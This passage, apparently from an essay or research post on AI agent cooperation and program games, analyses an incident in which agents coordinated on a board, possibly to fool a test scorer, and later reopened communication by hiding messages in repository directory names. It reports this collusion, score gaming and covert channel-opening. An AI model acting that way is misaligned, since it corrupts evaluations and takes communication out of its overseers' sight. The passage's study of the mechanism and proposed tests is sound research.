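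The incident shows that agents can exchange information on a large scale and organise joint work that nobody assigned them. It does not by itself show that they cooperated because they had read each other's decision procedures. An agent can request or promise help in a message, but the message doesn't determine what the agent does next. For the incident to resemble a program game, agents would have had to examine how others would respond to them and help only those that would help in return.

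There are simpler explanations. The agents had a common aim, and a way to fool the scorer could have helped all of them. They may also have been following instructions from other agents, or returning favours on a board where they could recognise one another.

The agents may also have sacrificed little. According to Xakep's *OpenAI опубликовала официальный отчет об июльском взломе Hugging Face* (2026), a Russian account of the reports, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks before the incident, and 93 per cent of the discussion on the board concerned these tasks. An agent stuck on one of them gave up almost nothing by failing. In Prisoner's Dilemma terms, c was close to zero, so even a slight benefit to the agent could have made helping worthwhile.

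Researchers could test for conditional cooperation by giving agents tasks they can solve, so that helping others means giving something up. They could vary whether an agent sees only its partner's messages or also the partner's instructions and reasoning, and include some partners that never help in return. If agents helped more when they could see more, but only when their partners would reciprocate, that would be evidence of the mechanism that supports cooperation in program games.

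The incident bears more directly on the proposal to limit what agents know about each other, because a designer can choose how much agents see of one another only if the agents cannot open channels of their own. OpenAI took the compromised repository offline and rebuilt it in early July, but on 8 July agents began communicating again by putting messages in the names of its directories.
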